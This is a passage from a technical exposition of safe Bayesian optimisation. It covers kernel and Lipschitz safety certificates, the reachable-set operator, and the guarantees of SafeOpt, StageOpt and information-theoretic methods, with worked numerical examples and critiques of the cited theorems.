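In *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise*, Lahr, Köhler and colleagues (2025) trace the noise-free result to a 1959 paper by Weinberger and Golomb. They extend it to noisy data by assuming a limit on the sum of the squared errors. In *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, Scharnhorst, Maddalena and colleagues (2021) instead assume a limit on the size of each error, and compute the lowest value that any function within the norm bound can take at x while fitting the data. For a single observation the two approaches agree, and the worst case is the lowest true value that the error allows. If the reading of 0.5 in the example could be off by 0.1, we must use v = 0.4, and the radius shrinks from 0.54 to 0.42 lengthscales.

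Tight bounds matter most when there is little data. In simulations by Lahr and colleagues, their bound was much narrower than a standard probabilistic one for small samples. With more readings, the probabilistic bound became the narrower of the two because it can average out independent errors.

### Reach depends on the margin

The table compares the certified radii for T = 0, in lengthscales of the squared exponential kernel. The Lipschitz column uses L = B/ℓ. These radii come from substituting the kernel into each bound and solving for the distance, and do not appear in any of the cited papers.

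| v/B | Lipschitz | Kernel distance | Textbook kernel bound | Tightest kernel bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.02 | 0.77 | 1.29 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.16 | 0.83 | 1.98 |

The textbook column shows the posterior mean minus B standard deviations. Without noise, the guaranteed multiplier from Berkenkamp and colleagues is B, so it gives exactly the same values. From a single good observation, this bound certifies a smaller region than the plain Lipschitz ball.

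For small margins, all four radii are about v/B lengthscales, so they shrink to zero as the margin does. An observation exactly at the threshold certifies nothing beyond itself, because q might cross the threshold there. A trial near the boundary of the true safe region is therefore weak evidence about what lies beyond, even though it is the closest trial the learner can safely make. With L = 2, a margin of 0.05 certifies a radius of only 0.025.

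At the other extreme, when the observed value at x′ is B, the tightest bound guarantees safety at any distance. The only function with norm at most B that reaches B at x′ is B · k(·, x′), which is positive everywhere under this kernel. More generally, the higher the value at x′, the less steeply the function can fall there without its norm exceeding B. For v = 0.9B, the slope at x′ is at most 0.44B/ℓ, less than half of what the Lipschitz column allows.

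The reach of the tightest bound therefore depends on the observation's height v as well as its margin v − T. For the Lipschitz and kernel-distance certificates, only the margin matters. With B = 1 and a margin of 0.5, for example, the tightest bound reaches 0.54 lengthscales if v = 0.5 and T = 0, but 0.74 lengthscales if v = 0.9 and T = 0.4.

### How a kernel certificate can cross a gap

As in the Lipschitz case, all inputs within the certified kernel distance of x′ are safe. But Fiedler notes that the kernel distance is in general independent of any distance already defined on the input space. An input halfway between x′ and x can therefore be farther from x′ in kernel distance than x is, and then the no-jumping argument fails.

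Under the squared exponential kernel, correlation falls steadily with ordinary distance, so one observation certifies an ordinary ball and can't reach across a gap. An observation can reach across a gap if the kernel rises again, as k = exp(−r²/8) cos(2πr) does, where r is the distance in one dimension. If v = 0.9B, a correlation of 0.44 is enough to certify an input. The correlation is 0.88 at r = 1, 0.61 at r = 2 and 0.32 at r = 3, so the observation certifies inputs at distances 1 and 2 but not 3. At r = 0.5 the correlation is −0.97, and the matching upper bound puts q at −0.77B or lower. The learner can therefore prove that the gap is unsafe and the far side is safe, provided the kernel has the right period.

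Several observations together can establish safety beyond an unsafe gap, even under the squared exponential kernel. For example, let B = 1, T = 0 and ℓ = 1, and suppose that exact trials at 0, 0.25 and 0.5 return 0.235, 0.088 and 0.007. The second drop is much smaller than the first, which suggests that the function will soon turn upwards. The smallest-norm function through the three points has a norm of 0.96, so with B = 1, q can differ little from it. The general bound gives an upper limit of −0.001 at 0.65 and a lower limit of 0.015 at 1. Every function that fits the data and the norm bound is therefore unsafe at 0.65 and safe at 1.

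A Lipschitz certificate can't use this pattern, so with L = B/ℓ = 1 the same three trials certify nothing to the right of 0.507. The kernel distance doesn't help either if the algorithm applies it from one certified input at a time, because each input certifies only an ordinary ball. To cross the gap, the algorithm needs a bound that combines all the observations.

Even then, a small change would lose the certificate. The lower limit at 1 would be −0.011 if the middle trial had returned 0.090 instead of 0.088, or −0.003 if B were 1.05 instead of 1. With the textbook bound, the limit would be −0.07, so a learner using SafeOpt's guaranteed multiplier would not have made the jump even with perfect measurements.

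## The largest region that repeated safe steps can reach

One safe observation certifies a ball of inputs around it as safe. We can then try any input in that ball, and a good result there can certify another ball. If we know the true safety function, we can work out where this process ends.

### The expansion operator

Sui and colleagues describe one round of expansion with an operator that turns a set S of safe inputs into a larger one:

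R_ε(S) = S ∪ {x : some x′ in S has q(x′) − ε − L · d(x, x′) ≥ T}.

The operator keeps all of S and adds every input within a distance of (q(x′) − ε − T)/L of some x′ in S. Here ε ≥ 0 is the accuracy to which the learner knows q inside S. When ε = 0, this distance is the radius of the Lipschitz ball around a noiseless observation. With noisy data, the learner's lower bound on q lies below the true value, and ε represents the gap.

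We apply the operator repeatedly, starting from the safe seed S₀. The sets grow towards a limit, the closure R̄_ε(S₀), called the *reachable set*. The learner can't compute this set because the operator uses the true values of q, but it serves as a benchmark for judging algorithms.

For example, let T = 0 and L = 1, and let q be made of straight line segments. It rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 2, falls to −0.5 at x = 5, rises to 1.5 at x = 9, and falls back to 0 at x = 12. The true safe region has two parts, from 0 to 4 and from 6 to 12. The seed is x = 3, where q = 0.5.

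| Applications of the operator | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.50 to 3.50 | 2.60 to 3.40 |
| 2 | 1.75 to 3.75 | 2.00 to 3.60 |
| 3 | 0.88 to 3.88 | 1.10 to 3.70 |
| 4 | 0.44 to 3.94 | 0.65 to 3.75 |
| Limit | 0 to 4, without the ends | 0.2 to 3.8, without the ends |

With ε = 0, each application halves the distance to the right-hand edge at x = 4. The steps shrink because the margin q − T shrinks, so the expansion approaches the edge but never reaches it. It never enters the second part, where q rises to 1.5, so the best value it finds is 1.

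The limits in the last row follow a general rule. Any input x that the operator adds satisfies q(x) ≥ q(x′) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ T + ε, so the expansion never reaches a point where q is below T + ε. Conversely, if a path leads from the seed to x and q stays at least m > 0 above T + ε along it, the learner can follow the path in steps of length m/L. Apart from edge points, the reachable set is therefore the part of {x : q(x) ≥ T + ε} that is connected to the seed. Berkenkamp and colleagues accordingly describe ε as a minimum slack on the safety constraints.

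On a continuous domain, this description does not depend on L. An overestimate of L makes the steps shorter but does not change the limit.

### Reachable, connected and safe

The reachable set lies inside the connected part of the true safe region that contains the seed, which in turn lies inside the whole true safe region. The reachable set is smaller than the connected part mostly because accuracy is limited. In the example, the learner cannot reach a strip 0.2 wide at each end when ε = 0.1, but misses only the two end points when ε = 0. Some differences remain even with perfect accuracy. If q dips to exactly T at one point between two hills, the safe region is connected there, but the certified radius at that point is zero, so the expansion stops.

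The connected part differs from the whole safe region because of gaps. If L is the only link between tested and untested inputs, better measurements on the near side of a gap don't change this difference.

The first of these inclusions can fail when there are several safety functions. Berkenkamp and colleagues then add x to the set if every safety function is guaranteed to be at least T at x, but the guarantees for different functions may come from different inputs x′. Suppose two functions have L = 1 and T = 0, and the seeds are −1 and 1. The first function equals 1 at −1 and 0 at 1, and the second equals 0 at −1 and 1 at 1. The seed at −1 guarantees that the first function is at least 0 at x = 0, and the seed at 1 guarantees the same for the second, so the operator adds x = 0 when ε = 0. But the first function may be −0.5 at x = 0.5, and the second may be −0.5 at x = −0.5. The learner has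 then reached a safe island at x = 0, with unsafe inputs between it and each seed.

### A corridor close to the threshold

Accuracy matters most where parts of the safe region are connected only through points barely above the threshold. Suppose L = 1 and a corridor in which q is only 0.05 above T joins two wide safe areas. If the learner's lower bounds stay 0.1 below the true values, it can never cross the corridor, because 0.05 − 0.1 is negative and no ball can extend into it. With ε = 0.04, the learner can cross in steps of 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.01, so a corridor of length 1 takes about 100 steps.

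The extra accuracy requires many more trials. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and a multiplier of 2, n repeated trials at one input give a confidence interval about 0.4/√n wide. Narrowing it to 0.1 takes 16 trials, and to 0.04 takes 100. Trials at neighbouring inputs also narrow the interval, so the learner doesn't need 100 new trials for every step.

Most implementations choose from a finite grid, which can close the corridor again. If neighbouring grid points are a distance h apart, the learner can move along a corridor with margin m only when

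m − ε ≥ L · h.

With ε = 0.04, the learner can't pass the corridor in the example if neighbouring points are more than 0.01 apart. Sui and colleagues ran their simulations on a 50 × 50 grid over the unit square, where neighbours are about 0.02 apart. On that grid, the learner could pass a corridor with a margin of 0.05 only if ε were below 0.03. With L = 3 instead of 1, it couldn't pass even if it knew q perfectly, because reaching the next point would take a margin of 0.06.

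On a grid, an overestimate of L shrinks the reachable set. A finer grid reduces this effect but needs many more candidate points, especially in higher dimensions. A spacing of 0.01 needs about 10,000 points in two dimensions and about 100 million in four.

### What SafeOpt guarantees

The user can set SafeOpt to stop once every point that might enlarge the certified set or have the best value has a confidence interval no wider than ε. SafeOpt doesn't use ε to choose trials.

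Sui and colleagues prove their guarantee for a finite set of inputs. They assume that every seed is safe, that L and B are valid, and that the noise has mean zero and a known bound. In the notation used here, with B as a bound on the norm itself, they set

β_t = 2B² + 300 γ_t ln³(t/δ),

where t is the number of the trial and δ is the failure probability that the user allows. Let t* be the smallest whole number that satisfies

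t* / (β_{t*} γ_{t*}) ≥ C₁ (|R̄₀(S₀)| + 1) / ε², with C₁ = 8 / ln(1 + σₙ⁻²).

Here |R̄₀(S₀)| is the number of inputs in the reachable set for ε = 0. With probability at least 1 − δ, every trial in the run is safe and, from trial t* onwards, the input with the highest lower bound has a value within ε of the best value in R̄_ε(S₀).

The probability is over the measurement noise. The function can be any fixed function within the assumed limits, even one chosen by an adversary, as Berkenkamp and colleagues point out. This guarantee is stronger than the one for the drone flights, where a fixed multiplier of 2 limited the risk of each flight separately.

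The *information gain* γ_t is the most information that t noisy measurements could provide about q under the Gaussian process model, with the best choice of inputs. With prior variance 1 and noise variance 0.01, one measurement provides ½ ln(1 + 100) = 2.31 units. A second measurement at the same input adds only 0.34, while one at an uncorrelated input adds another 2.31. So γ_t rises quickly while some places are unexplored, and slowly once every input is close to a tested one. For the usual kernels it grows more slowly than t, which is why the left-hand side of the inequality can eventually become large enough.

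The proof divides the run into stages during which the certified set does not change.

1. Within a stage, the learner keeps testing the candidate with the widest interval. After n trials in the stage, that width is at most about √(C₁β_tγ_t/n).
2. Once every input that could enlarge the set has an interval narrower than ε, there are two possibilities. Either the next update enlarges the set, or the set already contains all of R̄_ε(S₀).
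3. Each enlargement adds at least one input, and the set never leaves R̄₀(S₀). There can therefore be at most |R̄₀(S₀)| enlargements. The extra 1 in the formula allows for a last stage in which the learner locates the best value.

This count needs a finite domain. On a continuous domain, the number of reachable inputs is infinite, so the formula gives no stopping time. The worked example has the same problem because the set keeps growing by ever smaller amounts.

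The numbers are far from practical. Take B = 1, σₙ = 1, δ = 5% and an information gain of 10. At trial 30, the formula for β_t gives a multiplier of about 890 standard deviations. A later result, which the StageOpt algorithm described below uses, replaces it with

β_t^{1/2} = B + σₙ √(2(γ_{t−1} + 1 + ln(1/δ))),

or about 6.3 in this case. But even with this multiplier, ε = 0.1, 100 reachable inputs and an information gain that stayed at 10, t* would be about 46 million. The bound allows for the possibility that the set grows by one input at a time and that the learner has to narrow its intervals afresh after each enlargement. Real runs are much faster. In the illustration by Sui and colleagues, the certified set was close to R̄₀(S₀) after 100 trials.

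For some kinds of noise, the formula may give no finite t*. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* proves a guarantee of the same form for heavy-tailed noise, but its multiplier can grow too quickly for the inequality ever to hold. The paper treats growth no faster than √t as enough for a finite stopping time, and reports such growth in one simulated robot experiment. But the formula requires growth slower than √t, because γ_t also increases with t.

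A learner can take only safe steps and still not reach the edge of the reachable set. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler method that always tests the certified input with the highest upper bound. On 100 random functions with 100 seeds each, the simpler method did worse on average. It sometimes got stuck at a local optimum because the inputs that would have enlarged the certified set were near the threshold, so they looked unrewarding.

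### StageOpt: expand first, then optimise

SafeOpt compares uncertainties to choose between enlarging the certified set and looking for the best input. These uncertainties can be on different scales, for example when safety is a temperature and performance is a gripping force. StageOpt, introduced in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018), avoids the comparison by splitting the run into two stages. The first stage tests only inputs that could enlarge the certified set, always taking the most uncertain one. Once all of these have intervals narrower than ε, the second stage uses an ordinary optimiser that may choose any certified input. The first stage need not measure performance, so physicians in a clinical trial could begin by asking only whether each stimulus is comfortable.

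The first stage is guaranteed to cover R̄_ε(S₀) by a stopping time of the same form as SafeOpt's, and the second to find a value within a chosen tolerance of the best in the region found. The proofs also show that the certified set always stays inside R̄₀(S₀), so the final set is somewhere between R̄_ε(S₀) and R̄₀(S₀). In the corridor example with ε = 0.1, the theorem doesn't guarantee a way through, but a run can still get through if its lower bounds in the corridor are less than 0.05 below the true values.

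Sui and colleagues compared StageOpt and SafeOpt on random functions, with 30 function combinations and 10 seeds for each setting. StageOpt enlarged the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good inputs sooner. The safety threshold was half a standard deviation above the safety function's mean, and the seeds were more than one standard deviation above the mean, so every run started more than half a standard deviation above the threshold. A seed within ε of the threshold would have had no guaranteed expansion.

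StageOpt also chose spinal stimulation patterns for a tetraplegic patient, in 564 trials over ten weeks. None of the patterns was unsafe, and after about 400 trials the results were clearly better than the physicians' best choice. The physicians were confident that the algorithm had reached the total safe region after 300 to 400 trials. But a certified set also stops growing at a gap, and the paper notes that the best setting may be in a part of the safe region that is disconnected from the seed.

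### Why Lipschitz knowledge alone allows nothing more

Sui and colleagues say it is easy to see that no algorithm that knows q only to within ε can certify an input outside R̄_ε(S₀). The argument is short, but it depends on several premises. Take the most favourable case, with ε = 0, and write C for the reachable set R̄₀(S₀). The premises are:

- The domain is finite, and there is one safety function.
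- The learner knows L and the seed, and nothing else about q.
- It learns about q only from trials at inputs it chooses.
- It must be safe for *every* function with Lipschitz constant L that is safe on the seed.

Now consider the lowest function that the data could allow if the learner knew q perfectly on all of C:

q_low(x) = the largest value of q(x′) − L · d(x, x′) over all x′ in C.

1. Inside C, q_low equals q. Choosing x′ = x shows that it is at least q(x), and the Lipschitz condition on q shows that it is no more than q(x).
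2. q_low has Lipschitz constant L, because each function q(x′) − L · d(x, x′) has it and taking the largest of them preserves it.
3. Outside C, q_low is below T everywhere. If it were at least T at some x, then some x′ in C would satisfy q(x′) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ T. The operator would add x, but C is the limit and has nothing left to add.
4. As long as the learner stays in C, its measurements have the same distribution whether the true function is q or q_low. It therefore takes its first step outside C equally often in both cases, and under q_low that step is unsafe.

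A method that guarantees safety with probability 1 − δ for every such function can therefore leave C with probability at most δ, for any acquisition function and any number of trials.

In the worked example, q_low follows q up to x = 4 and then keeps falling with slope −1. At x = 9 it equals −5, while the true value is 1.5. No trial on the near side can tell the two functions apart. (The example has a continuous domain, where q_low may equal T at edge points such as x = 4, so step 3 holds everywhere outside except at those points.)

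When ε is positive, the corresponding adversarial function is q lowered by ε inside the set, with the same steepest descent outside. This function is consistent with everything a learner knows if all the learner's lower bounds are ε too low. A learner with tighter lower bounds at some inputs can rule this function out, which is how a run can extend beyond R̄_ε(S₀).

### The objection from the kernel

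The second premise does not hold for SafeOpt, because the algorithm also assumes a kernel and a norm bound B, which it needs to compute its confidence intervals. A function can satisfy the Lipschitz condition but violate the norm bound, and the learner may then disregard it.

The adversary q_low usually has sharp corners, but every function in the space of the squared exponential kernel is infinitely smooth. On a continuous domain, a q_low with corners is therefore outside that space. On a finite domain, some function in the space matches any given set of values, as Sui and colleagues note, but that function's norm may be larger than B.

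In the earlier example of a kernel certificate that crosses a gap, three trials and a norm bound of 1 certified x = 1, which lies beyond an unsafe stretch. With L = 1, the lowest Lipschitz function through the same data equals −0.493 at x = 1. Any function that matches the three trials and takes this value at x = 1 has a norm of at least about 4.5 under that kernel, so the norm bound of 1 rules it out and the impossibility argument no longer applies.

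So Berkenkamp and colleagues go too far in calling the reachable set "the best we can do without violating the safety constraints". It is the best that the Lipschitz constant L can justify. The original SafeOpt stays within this set because it uses the kernel to bound q only at inputs it has already certified, and uses L alone to certify new ones.

The variant that also certifies inputs directly from their confidence bounds can expand the certified set beyond R̄₀(S₀), so Sui and colleagues replace |R̄₀(S₀)| + 1 in the stopping time with the size of the whole domain. The guarantee still covers only the best value in R̄_ε(S₀), so the theorem doesn't quantify how much the variant gains. If the variant drops L entirely, it also loses the guarantee of exploration, according to *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*.

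That paper keeps the guarantee by replacing L · d in the operator with B · d_k, the norm bound times the kernel distance. This doesn't answer the objection, because although every function with norm at most B satisfies the resulting condition, so do many functions with larger norms, including some that a learner who knows B could exclude.

In practice, the extra reach may be small. In the three-trial example, raising B by 5% removed the certificate across the gap. The objection shows that learners that rely on their kernel can go beyond the reachable set, but not that they often get much farther.

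### A reachable set without a Lipschitz constant

If confidence bounds alone determine what is safe, the certified set depends on the particular run, because a Gaussian process generalises differently from each set of noisy data. We therefore need another way to define how far a learner should get. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2022) measures success by the uncertainty that remains inside the certified set.

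Their algorithm looks for the certified input x whose trial would reveal the most, on average, about whether some other input z, anywhere in the domain, is safe. They prove that if the certified set eventually stops gaining inputs, and the predicted mean inside it stays bounded, then the posterior variance falls below any chosen level at every input in the set.

If a certified input remained uncertain, it would always be worth testing, because a trial there would provide at least a fixed amount of information about its safety. But the total information from N trials is limited by γ_N, which grows more slowly than N, so the gain per trial must tend to zero. The algorithm therefore can't leave such an input untested forever.

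This rules out one failure, in which the learner neglects an uncertain area whose exploration would have enlarged the set, but it doesn't establish how large the set becomes. "Indefinitely" has a weak meaning here because inputs can lose certification in this version, so a set that keeps losing and regaining the same inputs would satisfy the theorem.

The time limit is again very large. The information from testing an input falls exponentially as its variance shrinks, because the learner is already nearly sure that the input is safe. If the predicted mean can be as large as 1 and the noise variance is 0.01, the limit for bringing the variance down to 0.01 everywhere is more than 10²¹ trials.

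In a second paper, *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), Bottero, Luis and colleagues define a reachable set directly. They call a posterior *well behaved* if its confidence intervals have contained the true function at every input in every round. Applying their operator once to a set S works as follows.

1. Consider every possible data set that gives a well-behaved posterior and determines q to within ε at all inputs in S.
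2. For each of these posteriors, find the inputs that it certifies as safe.
3. Keep only the inputs that all of them certify.

Repeating this step from the seed gives the largest region that every well-behaved posterior can certify at accuracy ε. They prove that, on a finite domain, their certified set eventually contains all of this region with probability at least 1 − δ. This takes at most the time needed to reach accuracy ε multiplied by the number of truly safe inputs.

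This definition includes what the kernel implies, so the objection to the Lipschitz version does not apply. It does not use distance, and in principle the region could extend across a gap. But it is much harder to use, because we would have to check every admissible data set, whereas with the Lipschitz operator we can work out the reachable set for a known function by hand, as in the table above. There is also no argument that a learner cannot certify points outside this region, since a learner with particularly informative data may certify points that are not certified under every well-behaved posterior.

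Dropping L also avoids the problem of choosing its value. Bottero and colleagues tested a version of StageOpt that uses confidence bounds to certify inputs as safe and L only to decide which inputs might enlarge the safe set. The safety function was q(x) = e^{−x} + 0.05 with threshold T = 0, so q falls towards 0.05 as x increases and stays just above the threshold. When L was too high, the algorithm found no input that might enlarge the set once the predicted values came near the threshold. When L was too low, almost every input seemed able to enlarge the set, and the algorithm ran trials at low x, where q is far above the threshold.

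In a similar test in the 2024 paper, the best safe input lies beyond a stretch, from x = 0 to 2.3, where q comes very close to the threshold. The new algorithm first explored the easier side, then measured q in that stretch accurately enough to cross it. Versions of SafeOpt whose L was too high or too low took longer to cross.

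## What unlimited data inside the safe region reveals outside it

If the learner could run unlimited trials in the region where it is allowed to sample, the noise would average out and it would eventually know q exactly there. Any remaining uncertainty about a point outside would come from the model's assumptions about how q continues beyond the region. The local-exploration theorem can't measure that uncertainty.

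### Irreducible uncertainty

Hübotter, Treven and colleagues (2024), in *Transductive Active Learning*, give the remainder a name and a formula. If S is the permitted region, the *irreducible uncertainty* at x is the variance of q(x) given the exact value of q everywhere in S:

η²(x) = Var[q(x) | q on S].

For a finite S, this is the usual posterior variance with every point of S tested and the noise set to zero. It is zero inside S and usually positive outside.

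If S is a single point and the kernel is squared exponential with prior variance 1, then η² = 1 − k², so η is 0.80 one lengthscale away. In the earlier example with a noise variance of 0.01, the standard deviation at that distance was already 0.80 after one trial, so repeating the trial forever would hardly reduce it.

In general, the posterior variance at x is η²(x) plus a reducible part that comes from not yet knowing q exactly on S. No rule for choosing trials in S can bring the variance below η²(x).

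### How fast the reducible part shrinks

Hübotter and colleagues study two rules that aim at a set A of target points, which may lie outside S. The first, ITL, picks the trial in S that gives the most information about q on A. The second, VTL, picks the trial that most reduces the sum of the variances over A. For both rules, they prove that after N trials every target x satisfies

σ²(x) ≤ η²(x) + C · γ_{A,S}(N) / √N.

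Here γ_{A,S}(N) is the most information that N noisy trials in S could provide about q on A, and C does not depend on N. For targets inside S, the bound improves to a constant times γ_{A,S}(N)/N.

The theorem assumes that S and A are finite, that q is a draw from a Gaussian process with known mean and kernel, and that the noise is independent and normal with known variance. It also requires the information gain γ_N to grow more slowly than N, and returns to diminish, meaning that having other data never makes a trial more useful to the learner.

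ITL meets this last condition if A contains all of S, but the condition can fail when the targets are outside S. Hübotter and colleagues give the example of two uncorrelated quantities that each have the same correlation with a target. If that correlation is 0.7, an exact reading of the first provides 0.34 units of information. A reading of the second then provides another 1.62, because the two together leave only 2% of the target's variance unexplained. A rule that looks one trial ahead can undervalue such combinations. The paper extends the analysis to these cases with an extra factor that the learner can compute as it goes.

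The bound converges only if γ_N grows more slowly than √N, because the theorem divides by √N. For Matérn kernels in d dimensions, γ_N is known to grow like N^{d/(2ν+d)}, up to logarithmic factors, so the condition holds only if d < 2ν. The Matérn-1/2 kernel doesn't satisfy it even in one dimension. On a finite domain the bound still converges, because γ_N eventually grows only like log N.

The constant C can be very large, because in the proof for ITL it includes the number of points in S divided by the smallest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix. For a squared exponential kernel with prior variance 1, noise variance 0.01 and grid points a tenth of a lengthscale apart, C is about 800 with two points and about 180,000 with three. It grows this much because the third value is almost predictable from the other two, which makes the smallest eigenvalue close to zero. With three points, even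 if γ_{A,S} stayed at 10, the reducible part of the bound would take about 3 × 10¹⁶ trials to fall below 0.01.

### The guarantee for safe optimisation

A second theorem covers a fixed function with norm at most B. With probability at least 1 − δ, the prediction error at every target is at most β^{1/2}(η(x) + ν), where ν² is the reducible part of the first bound. The multiplier β^{1/2} has the same form as StageOpt's, so it grows with the information gain. With B = 1, a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and δ = 5%, the multiplier rises from 1.5 at an information gain of 10 to 5.5 at a gain of 1,000.

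More data therefore shrinks ν in the bound at an outside point x, but it also raises the multiplier on η(x), and η(x) itself doesn't shrink. The learner can keep its earlier, narrower intervals, as SafeOpt does, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the resulting error bound will approach B · η(x), the limit for a learner who knows q exactly on S.

For safe Bayesian optimisation, S is the certified safe set and grows during the run. The targets are all inputs that could still be both safe and optimal, including uncertified ones. Hübotter and colleagues define a reachable set by repeatedly adding every x for which

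q(x) − β^{1/2}(η(x) + ε) ≥ T

holds for each safety function. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe and the learner eventually finds an input within ε of the best one in this set. Like the reachable set of Bottero and colleagues, this one doesn't require a safe path to x.

The operator includes slightly too many points. A learner's lower bound can be 2β^{1/2}σ(x) below the true value, since the predicted mean may be β^{1/2}σ(x) too low and the learner subtracts the same amount again. The proof accounts for only one of these, so the η(x) in the condition needs a factor of 2. Hübotter and colleagues prove that the certified set stays within the true safe region. They also describe the reachable set as the largest that any safe algorithm can explore, but this doesn't follow from their proof, and a learner with the tighter kernel bound described earlier could certify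 more.

### Experiments with directed exploration

Hübotter and colleagues tested both rules on two synthetic problems and a simulated quadcopter. The quadcopter had to fly between two points within three seconds while staying at least half a metre above the ground. The learner tuned four gains, each between 0 and 20, starting from one safe setting. Its model of the constraint had a prior mean of −0.5, below the threshold of zero, and a Matérn-5/2 kernel with a lengthscale of 0.1, so the range of each gain was 200 lengthscales wide. The multiplier was 10.

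Neither ITL nor VTL caused a violation in any of the 25 runs. An optimiser that weighs the probability of a violation but has no certified set averaged 1.6 violations in its first 50 trials. In all three problems, ITL and VTL found settings at least as good as those found by several versions of SafeOpt and by the information-theoretic method of Bottero and colleagues. VTL generally did slightly better than ITL. Hübotter and colleagues attribute the advantage over SafeOpt to expanding less cautiously and to not expanding towards inputs already known to be mediocre.

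A separate experiment tested whether ITL could cross a gap. The safety function had three safe bumps, and the learner initially knew of safe inputs on two of them. Within 100 trials, ITL found the third and SafeOpt did not. But the model used a linear kernel applied to a sine of the input, with a prior mean of 0.1x, so q is 0.1x plus an unknown multiple of one sine wave. Knowing q exactly at almost any input determines that multiple, and then η is zero everywhere. The experiment shows what a learner can do with a correct and very restrictive model, but it is little evidence of what one can do with an ordinary kernel.

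### A case that can be solved exactly

We can calculate exactly how far unlimited data reaches for the Matérn-1/2 kernel in one dimension. (The calculations in this subsection are not in the cited papers.) With prior variance 1, the kernel is k = exp(−d/ℓ), where d is the distance between two inputs. Suppose the learner knows q perfectly on an interval with right endpoint a, and q(a) = v > 0. The threshold is T = 0 and the multiplier is b.

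1. Take an input x′ inside the interval and an input x beyond the edge. The distance from x′ to x is the sum of the distances from x′ to a and from a to x. Exponentials turn sums into products, so k(x′, x) = k(x′, a) · k(a, x).
2. Once we know q(a), the remaining covariance between q(x′) and q(x) is k(x′, x) − k(x′, a) · k(a, x), which is zero. For jointly normal values, this means independence. It is the *Markov property*: given the edge value, the rest of the interval carries no information about what lies beyond.
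3. At a distance d beyond the edge, the predicted mean is therefore v · exp(−d/ℓ), and the variance is 1 − exp(−2d/ℓ). This variance is η².
4. The learner certifies the input if v · exp(−d/ℓ) ≥ b√(1 − exp(−2d/ℓ)). Squaring both sides and solving for d gives

d ≤ (ℓ/2) · ln(1 + v²/b²).

For b = 2, perfect knowledge of the function on the whole interval certifies safety only up to 0.11 lengthscales beyond the edge if the edge value v is 1, and 0.005 lengthscales if v is 0.2. For small v, the reach is about ℓv²/(2b²), so halving v divides the reach by four, whereas it only halves a Lipschitz step.

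Suppose the learner repeatedly moves its edge forward and learns the new stretch perfectly. If q falls linearly to the threshold, losing 1 per lengthscale, and the learner starts one lengthscale from the crossing, it needs eight steps to cover half the distance and about 70 to cover nine tenths. It never reaches the crossing, because its steps shrink to zero as v does.

The learner can't reach the far side of the unsafe stretch either. Beyond the edge, the mean falls and the uncertainty rises, so the certified inputs always form one unbroken interval. To certify the far side, the learner would have to certify the unsafe stretch too, and it can't do that while its confidence bounds are valid, however much data it collects on the near side.

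If the learner relies on a norm bound B instead of a fixed multiplier, the interior matters only because the function's behaviour there accounts for part of the norm. The multiplier b then becomes √(B² − ‖s‖²), where s is the smallest-norm function that matches everything known. This can lengthen the steps, but the certified inputs still form one interval.

### Smoother Matérn kernels

A function drawn from the Matérn-3/2 model has a slope at every point, so knowing the function perfectly on an interval also gives its slope at the edge. Under this kernel, once we know the value and slope at the edge, the rest of the interval adds no information about the function beyond it. The table compares the reach, in lengthscales, for b = 2 when the slope at the edge is zero.

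| Edge value v | Matérn-1/2 | Matérn-3/2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.030 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.12 |
| 0.05 | 0.0003 | 0.047 |

The smoother kernel certifies inputs much farther away, especially when q is low at the edge, but the certified inputs still form one interval. With Matérn-5/2 they may not, because data inside the safe region also reveal the curvature of q at the edge. If q is falling but curving upwards there, the model can predict that it will dip below the threshold and then rise back above it.

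The gaps that a learner can cross in this way are tiny. Let ℓ = 1, and suppose that at the edge the function has a value of 0.0002, a slope of −0.068 and a second derivative of 10.3, which is about two prior standard deviations. The predicted function is below zero between 0.0045 and 0.0089 lengthscales beyond the edge. At 0.022 lengthscales, the lower bound with a multiplier of 2 is 0.0006, so the learner can certify that input, but only if it has measured the curvature almost perfectly.

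### The no-empty-ball property

In more dimensions, or with kernels that have no simple Markov property, we need another way to tell whether η is positive. Vazquez and Bect (2007) provide one in *Convergence properties of the expected improvement algorithm*, which studies an optimiser with no safety constraint. A kernel has the *no-empty-ball property* if the variance at a point goes to zero only when trials come arbitrarily close to that point. So if some ball around the point contains no trials, the variance at the point stays above a positive bound, however many trials the learner runs elsewhere.

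Vazquez and Bect prove that a stationary kernel has this property if its spectral density, which gives the weight of each frequency in the kernel, falls no faster than some inverse power of the frequency. All Matérn kernels qualify. The proof constructs a nonzero function that equals zero at every data point.

1. Suppose no trial ever falls inside a certain ball around y. Under the condition on the spectral density, the kernel's function space contains a smooth bump ω that is positive at y and exactly zero outside the ball.
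2. If q were equal to ω, every noiseless trial would return zero, and the model would predict zero at y. The error would be ω(y).
3. By the textbook kernel bound, which Petit, Bect and Vazquez (2022) also state in *Relaxed Gaussian Process Interpolation*, the error is at most σ(y) · ‖ω‖. Hence σ(y) ≥ ω(y)/‖ω‖, and the right-hand side does not depend on the number of trials.

For the Matérn-1/2 kernel in one dimension, if the learner knows q perfectly everywhere except within a distance r of y, the standard deviation at y is √tanh(r/ℓ). If the unexplored stretch is only 0.2 lengthscales wide, then r = 0.1ℓ and the standard deviation is 0.32. With a multiplier of 2, the predicted value at y must be at least 0.63, even though the learner knows q perfectly on both sides.

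A learner on one side of a gap has no data in the gap or beyond it, so under these kernels it can never be certain about the far side. But certification doesn't require certainty, so the learner in the Matérn-5/2 example can still cross its tiny gap.

### When an interval determines the whole function

The squared exponential kernel fails the condition because its spectral density is a Gaussian curve, which falls faster than any power. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for the no-empty-ball property, so this failure alone doesn't prove that the kernel lacks the property. *Examples of inconsistency in optimization by expected improvement* (Yarotsky, 2012) proves that the kernel does lack it.

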